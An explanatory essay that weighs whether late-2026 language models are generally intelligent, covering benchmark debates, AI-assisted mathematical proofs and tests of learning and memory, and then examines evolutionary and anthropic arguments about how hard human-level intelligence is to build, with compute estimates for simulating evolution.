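Chen and colleagues compared the abilities of machines and people in *Nature* in February 2026 and concluded that the best language models were already generally intelligent. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such claims, replied with two colleagues that high test scores don't show general ability. Some of the arguments in that exchange are already out of date, because AI has since helped to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and to complete software projects that engineers could not have managed without it.

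### An inference from behaviour

Chen and colleagues use a common definition, by which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that people meet this definition, and set aside LeCun's view that nobody has general intelligence. They require breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and real competence in each. A pocket calculator fails because it has no breadth. Johnson lists four things that Chen and colleagues don't require of a machine: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and abilities beyond the human range.

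Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains her answers and talks sensibly about other things, her teachers conclude that she is intelligent without examining her brain. She might have memorised one answer or guessed another, but luck and memory become less believable explanations as the correct answers accumulate. Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to machines, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

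1. The *Turing-test* tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The *expert* tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The *superhuman* tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They held that the best models had reached the expert tier. They thought a machine did not have to reach the superhuman tier to be generally intelligent, because hardly any person reaches it.

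Conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence than it looks. In a 2025 experiment, interrogators who chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen only half the time, so the interrogators must have relied on cues that were poor guides to who was human, let alone who was intelligent. An olympiad medal is much better evidence, because the problems are new and a friendly manner doesn't help solve them.

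### Parrots, bodies, goals and slow learning

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail at truly new problems. Recent mathematics has refuted the prediction about new problems, but the claim about understanding is harder to test. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He uses this example, which is Block's imaginary machine again, to argue that how a machine works is relevant evidence of whether it is intelligent. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit by its appearance, but appearance isn't enough if she knows that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

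That is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, with questions that can't have been in the machines' training data. But Maudlin goes further and says that no output, however good, could show by itself that a system was intelligent. His disagreement with Chen is then about what "intelligent" means, because the two could agree on everything the machine can do.

Other critics hold that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it contacted them only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, so they can't dismiss a human ability such as motor control as an "anthropocentric" requirement. They could instead call motor control an exception, which "almost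 all" permits, but they would then have to say how many exceptions are too many.

They also accept that current models don't form goals of their own and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when someone consulted it. Will Conner replied on the same page that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. An AI agent that repairs a program already does some of this, because it has to decide which file to read and which fault to fix first. It lacks a reason to start work unprompted, but that seems to be a difference in motivation rather than ability.

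Chen and colleagues' answer about learning is their least convincing. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Their reply is that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of a skill that both already have. But if an office replaces its billing system, and one clerk learns the new system in a day while another needs a year, the two can't do the same job, even if they were equally good with the old system.

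### What benchmark scores can show

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks isolate one skill under controlled conditions, and that developers can train models to do well on them. They cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which medical models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the information it needs is probably exploiting clues in the test.

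Chen and colleagues can answer that they rely on many tests, and that it would be hard to find exploitable clues in all of them. Having many tests helps less if they share a format. Success on a thousand short questions with known answers may be weak evidence that a machine can complete a month-long project with no answer sheet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that such scores are not enough, however many there are.

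They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. But the pigeons' limits would show in their behaviour on a different task, so the example supports broader testing.

Their evidence about judgement is more useful. In a study by Loru and colleagues, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people became cautious and the models stayed confident. Chen and colleagues answer complaints about AI's false statements, often called *hallucinations*, by saying that people have false memories too, but this doesn't address the difference in confidence. As a commenter on Daily Nous observed, a philosophy professor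 can usually say which parts of her answer she is unsure of, and someone who relies on her needs that information.

The economic evidence in the reply is much weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and 2023 studies of which job tasks AI could do. The estimate depends on how widely and profitably firms use AI, as well as on what AI can do. The studies can't show what the models of late 2026 can do, because they examined models three years older.

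Finally, they say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the older standard. That definition does emphasise a wide range of environments. But it gives every agent a score and sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it can't be used to show that current models fall short.

### Ten abilities scored separately

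*A Definition of AGI*, which lists Marcus among its authors, offers a more detailed comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human psychological tests to measure ten abilities, worth ten points each. A machine with 100 points would match a well-educated adult in all of them. The results for two OpenAI models were as follows:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
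| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The most serious gap was in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, where both models scored zero. A full score there would have raised GPT-5 only to 67, because it also lost points for vision, speed and working memory.

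Adding up the points makes memory a tenth of the total, so a system that can't retain anything from one session to the next could still score 90 out of 100. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could be generally intelligent. Fourati's average, which penalises weaknesses more heavily, would cut GPT-5's score by more than half.

A human case makes the disagreement clearer. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ was above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Most people would say he was intelligent, but far fewer would say he could do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, which is the definition of general intelligence that Chen and colleagues start from.

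*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as an open question whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine. Repeating a string of digits, for example, tests a person's short-term memory because the digits are gone once the examiner has spoken them, but a language model may have the whole string in its input and only need to copy it.

These scores now describe old models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November 2026, and nobody seems to have published newer scores on the same scale or results from Google DeepMind's ten-faculty test. The evidence about current models therefore comes from particular achievements, which are impressive but don't cover all ten abilities.

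### Mathematics in late 2026

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recounts how quickly machines advanced in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. In October, it released hundreds more results. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

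On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by supposing that each whole number *x* has a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. These chances add up to about 78,630 primes below a million, while the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

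The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two tools to confirm that the code proved the right statement, and several independent programs to check the proof itself.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. If it had, he says, Claude wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. That standard is far too high for human-level AI, because the average adult couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance. Marcus is confusing general intelligence with superintelligence, a mistake Chen and colleagues warned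 about.

Marcus is right that Alpöge contributed a great deal. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits it with an essential step that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians.

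Machines have needed less help with other problems. On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A linear transformation of three-dimensional space always leaves some line or plane in place as a whole. A rotation, for instance, keeps its axis where it is. The problem is whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, a particular kind of infinite-dimensional space. The answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that an internal Claude model found a transformation that leaves nothing in place except the zero point and the whole space. It found the proof on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed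 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three checkers.

Claude had read a construction that OpenAI published in October for a related but easier problem. That construction kept the blocks of the transformation separate, but Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Nobody had found this combination before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed earlier machine proofs as recombinations of existing techniques, and someone could say the same of this one, but mathematicians also build on what they have read. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, "recombination" also describes some of the most admired work that people do.

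Whether these results reach the superhuman tier depends on what counts as revolutionary. They clearly qualify on difficulty alone, because they settle questions that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. It is too early to say whether they will change mathematics. Marcus complains that the Riemann proof has yielded no new techniques so far. The proof is also hard to read, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. The tier also covers science in general, and reaching it in mathematics does not mean a machine has reached it in biology.

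Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. The comparison is poor in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and hold conversations. His better point is that Lean and Mathlib, its library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics, let a machine check exactly when it has succeeded, and few other fields have anything like them. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Marcus is, largely agrees about where the methods will work. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making better AI, which is why the result alarms him.

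### Practical work and physical skill

Machines have advanced outside mathematics too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the company's new model did in tests before its release in November. The model helped engineers move programs from one technical system to another where this would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

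This is closer to the evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues said was missing, because these are whole pieces of work rather than exam questions. It also weakens their claim that models struggle with long tasks. So does the fact that the model spent 30 hours writing out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check.

A list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed at similar work, though, and a company announcing a product has an incentive to choose its best examples. To compare the machine with people, evaluators would have to pick a large set of projects in advance and give them to both. The result would depend on which people they chose. An architect might do very well on building plans but fail every animation, so a machine could lose to a specialist on each project and still beat any one person over the whole set. Each project would also come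 with a brief and end on delivery, so even a high score would show little about whether a machine could settle into a job and get better at it.

Anthropic also reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", which is surprising for systems that critics have called disembodied. But progress on an evaluation doesn't show that a machine could work safely in someone's kitchen, where a wet glass can slip and objects are often moved.

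Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Nothing in the late-2026 record rules this out, but the record does show that people are bad at guessing which abilities machines will lack. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected one in about 2035. Someone who says today that machines can't do a certain kind of thinking needs a recent test to support that claim.

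### Which disagreements a measurement could settle

Some of this dispute would continue even if everyone agreed about what machines can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, criticizes them for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. One can use the first term loosely, for any mind with broad abilities, and reserve the second for a machine that could take over nearly all human mental work. Current models are generally intelligent in the loose sense, because they do well in many unrelated fields, including on problems that nobody had solved. Whether they meet the stricter standard depends partly on definitions, such as whether motor control counts as a cognitive task, and partly on three abilities that researchers could measure.

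The most important ability to test is learning on the job. Researchers could place a machine and human newcomers in the same unfamiliar office for three months, with the same documents and colleagues, and give them the same new tasks each week. The machine would probably start ahead because it knows more, so the researchers should compare how much each improves. If the people kept getting better and the machine did not, Chen and colleagues' reply about the chess masters would fail, because the machine would never reach the level that their slow learner eventually does.

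Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026) describes a language model, developed by researchers at six American universities, that improves by rewriting its own weights, the numbers normally set during training. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had imagined a machine that learned by altering its own instructions. An office trial would show whether such a method works on ordinary jobs and whether the model forgets old skills as it learns new ones.

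Lasting memory needs a separate test, because a machine could remember everything without learning anything from it. An examiner could teach the machine some facts and a procedure, correct one of the facts a week later, and then have it hold thousands of unrelated conversations. Months later, she would set a task that required the corrected fact but didn't mention it. The machine could use whatever storage it normally has, including notes. A machine that had stored the fact but didn't look it up would fail, as would a person who did the same.

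Physical skill is hard to test because a clumsy robot would make any controller look incompetent. To separate the controller's skill from the robot's limitations, researchers could have people operate the same robot by remote control, using only its cameras and sensors, in homes unfamiliar to both them and the AI. If people could clear a table without breaking plates and the AI could not, the fault would lie in the AI's control of the robot rather than in the robot's hands.

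## What the evolution of intelligence shows about building it

The human brain evolved without a designer. Natural selection preserved variations that helped animals survive and reproduce, and over hundreds of millions of years it turned simple nets of nerve cells into human brains. Engineers can plan ahead, which natural selection cannot, so they might be able to build something equally intelligent in much less time.

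The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He noted that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and thought this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible, and engineers surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued more generally that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

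Moravec thought AI mainly lacked processing power. He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow and that engineers could close the gap in ten years, but ten years passed without a machine of human-level intelligence. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that even a billion times more power would guarantee success with the ideas of the day.

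The comparison with flight has held up better. Engineers built flying machines without repeating evolution's process, and the power of engines relative to their weight was a good guide to when people would fly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic, before the first aeroplanes, who objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines from the survivors of each round of crashes. But flight is a favourable example. No factory can make a copy of itself from soil, air, water and sunlight, as grass does. Moravec's principle is plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it can't be used to predict how long the work will take.

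Chalmers's version has two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI within centuries. He considers several objections, including that evolution may have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to duplicate, or enormous luck. He answers them by specifying in both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects that such luck was involved can reject the first premise instead.

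### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people often run together. The *argument from problem difficulty* has four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, building it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

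The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps steps 1 and 2 but replaces the others with a claim about computing power. Programmers can already evolve software by making many variants, keeping the best and varying those again. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the selection that produced human brains, and will get similar results.

Step 3 needs support from outside biology, because fossils and genes don't show how capable engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom add that too much confidence in engineers would make the evidence from evolution irrelevant. If engineers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution, it wouldn't matter whether intelligence was that difficult to evolve.

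Both arguments depend on step 2. It looks safe, since evolution did produce human intelligence, but a process can succeed once by luck.

### Why intelligence would look easy to anyone who asked

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it.

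People would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether or not that was likely, because planets where it hadn't evolved would have nobody to notice. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, someone who interviewed only lottery winners would find that all of them had winning tickets, however unlikely each win was.

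Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment called God's coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules but can see only their own room. You are one of them, and your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

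According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, a group of observers who actually exist. Here, that group is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a ten in a thousand (1%) chance if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

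Under the *self-indication assumption*, your own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

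The assumptions lead to very different conclusions when we replace the rooms with planets. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was hard or easy. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved then gives no reason to prefer Non-hard Intelligence. Under the self-indication assumption, Non-hard Intelligence starts out 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us.

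The first conclusion holds only if the universe is big enough. The observable universe may contain around 10²⁴ planets, but even with that many, it would almost certainly contain no intelligent beings under Hard Intelligence. If those were the only planets, our existence would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. The selection effect can hide such low odds only if the universe is infinite or vastly larger than the part we can observe, which cosmologists have not ruled out.

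The self-indication assumption favours the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose all other evidence made Hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, a trillion trillion times more likely than its rival. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. That person would also have to be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of it to begin with.

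Applying the assumption more carefully gives a less extreme answer. Human intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no signs of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers might live on an old planet in a galaxy that looks empty. The assumption may therefore favour an intermediate level of difficulty, though still far from Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that most observers like us live in computer simulations, and reach much the same conclusion.

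Anyone who doubts that we can learn about biology this easily has to look at evolution in more detail. The most useful evidence is about traits we could have existed without, such as echolocation in bats. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of the planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, even under the self-sampling assumption.

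### Octopuses, crows and elephants

*Convergent evolution* occurs when separate lineages independently develop similar traits. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago, and that of humans and elephants about 100 million years ago.

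Octopuses, crows and elephants are all good at solving problems. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After several failed attempts, it wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec also reports that when trainers put bells on elephants, the animals stuffed mud into the bells so they could steal bananas at night.

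Problem-solving had to evolve in our ancestors for humans to exist, but it also evolved separately in octopuses and crows, which our existence did not require. If getting from a simple nervous system to learning and tool use took extraordinary luck, it would be very unlikely to happen in several lineages on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think these animals rule out many of the ways human intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

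But the lineages may share some earlier piece of luck. All of them inherited a nervous system, which evolved only once in their common ancestry. Eyes have evolved independently perhaps 40 times, but all animals with eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that their common ancestor already had, so counting independent origins can make eyes seem easier to evolve than they are. The wormlike ancestor of octopuses and people may likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible.

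Like chess programs, animal brains might work in ways that don't scale up to human-level intelligence. If octopus intelligence is limited in this way, we can infer little from its repeated evolution about how easily a human mind could evolve.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. People have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many other species to extinction. The first technological species on a planet would then usually be the only one, even if intelligence were easy to evolve.

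In slides for a talk, Shulman gives three possible explanations of the animal evidence, assuming self-sampling. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. Going from the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a person may take great luck. Or our wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually extendible kind of brain. The first explanation should encourage engineers. Under either of the others, they might face a problem that evolution solved only by luck.

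### What the timing suggests

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence of luck in how long evolution took to produce people. They appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, but he saw no reason why intelligence should usually take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster than that, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took much longer, most planets would run out of time, and the lucky few that succeeded would tend to do so fairly late. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet has, and is therefore very rare.

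He explained the delay with *hard steps*, which are essential stages in evolution that, as he put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), are "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that a planet is habitable for a time *t*ₕ, and that *n* hard steps must happen in order, each with a small, constant chance per year. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete them within *t*ₕ, the fraction that have done so by an earlier time *t* is

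(*t*/*t*ₕ)ⁿ.

If there are *n* hard steps, the last is completed, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period, so more hard steps mean a later finish. Carter's figure of ten billion years for that period suggested only one or two hard steps. According to more recent models, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years, which would mean that people appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period.

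| Hard steps | Average completion, as a share of the habitable period | Chance of finishing by the 80% point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | about 1 in 5 billion |

On this model, evolution can't have depended on a hundred lucky steps, but the timing of the steps reveals almost nothing about how unlikely each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. Among those who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time on average, because anyone who spent long on one of them would have run out of time. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take them about as long as the other hard locks.

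The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. The lineages of people and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. If there were four hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the other three also fell within those six million years is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in this period. One sufficiently hard step would still be enough to stop engineers from building human-level intelligence.

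Evolution on Earth could also have been lucky in a way that we can't detect from how early intelligence appeared. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one type in a million can develop into a human brain, and whichever type comes first crowds out the rest. Intelligence would then be very rare, but on the lucky planets it would appear no later than if it were common. Engineers who chose a bad design would be better off than evolution on the unlucky planets, because they could abandon the design and start again.

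### Whether there were any hard steps

The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that perhaps none of these was improbable. Biologists often treat a step as unlikely if it seems to have happened only once, but there are other reasons it might look unique. The first organisms to make the step may have used up the resources or changed the environment so much that no others could follow. Or several lineages may have made the step, with all but one dying out without leaving a trace.

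An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence that an evolutionary step happened twice could disappear. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of today's plants and algae took in a bacterium that became the part of the cell where photosynthesis happens. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did something very similar with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, but only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned about them.

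Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for why people appeared so late. People need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Human beings could hardly have evolved before then, however easy the biological steps were. Carter had treated the Earth's environment as unchanging, so he had no such reason to expect a delay.

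This undermines Carter's inference that intelligence must be rare, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed an alternative to the hard-steps model that astronomers can test, but haven't falsified the model. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets around other stars, photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen were probably not hard steps.

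Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised model that allows for such delays. If the delays before the last step add up to Δ, its average time becomes

(*n* *t*ₕ + Δ)/(*n* + 1).

Watson estimates that the Earth needed about 1.5 billion years to respond to earlier steps, for instance while oxygen built up in the atmosphere. With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. His preferred account has three: oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He counts the last as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

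Two of the steps on Watson's list hardly matter to AI. A computer runs on electricity and doesn't need photosynthesis or a cell nucleus, so intelligent life could be extremely rare even if intelligence were easy to engineer. The step from other animals to people is the one that matters. Mills and colleagues cite a comparison of species that found no higher mental ability in humans without precursors in other animals. That makes a hard last step less likely but doesn't rule it out, because combining the precursors may have taken luck.

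### The cost of repeating evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires a computer powerful enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how powerful by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, and if each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ in total. Allowing ten times as many for all animals gives 10²⁵. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to run these neurons a billion times faster than in life, which is equivalent to running 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

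Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too low. Their least demanding method, which models groups of neurons together, needs 1 to 10 operations per second for each neuron, or 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ in total.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected minimum totals about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The last column of the table uses that estimate.

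| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Total operations | Multiple of a 2026 training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Single neurons, simplest model | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Single neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Neurons in many compartments | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ |

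Even the version that needs the least computation would take more than 200 trillion training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that growth would have to stop long before it reached these figures. An H100 chip can perform about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule with the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies use for training. At that rate, this version would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 40,000 years.

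Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution so faithfully, however. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and test each candidate on short puzzles instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, and admit that they have no good way to tell which. If the factor were 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵, today's companies could run the least demanding version.

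Simulating evolution could take more computation than this, because the estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate these, but might take millions of years. And if intelligence was hard to evolve, programmers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before it appeared on one.

The estimate also depends on where the simulation starts. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons for the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would take about 2 × 10³² operations with the method that needs the fewest, equal to about 150,000 of the 2026 training runs. That is still far too many, but it is more than a billion times fewer than for the whole history of nervous systems. Most of the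 estimated computation therefore goes into reaching the level of an ape, and the evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that this part of evolution depended less on luck than the later part.

### Capable AI without a rerun of evolution

Engineers have built machines that prove famous theorems and write complex software using far less computing power than this. The enormous figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power AI needs, because they are estimates for one very wasteful method. A forecaster who treated them as a minimum would have ruled out the machines of 2026.

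Part of the saving comes from a better search method. An animal's whole life affects natural selection only through the descendants it leaves. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change to each of the network's billions of weights would affect its errors, then adjusts all the weights together. Training can therefore improve the whole network slightly from a single example, without testing billions of variants.

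Language models also learn from text that people wrote. Evolution had to produce minds that could invent arithmetic, law and chemistry, whereas a model can read about all three. The resources used to train a model don't include those it took to produce the people who wrote the text, so the success of language models doesn't show that a blind process starting from nothing would easily produce intelligence.

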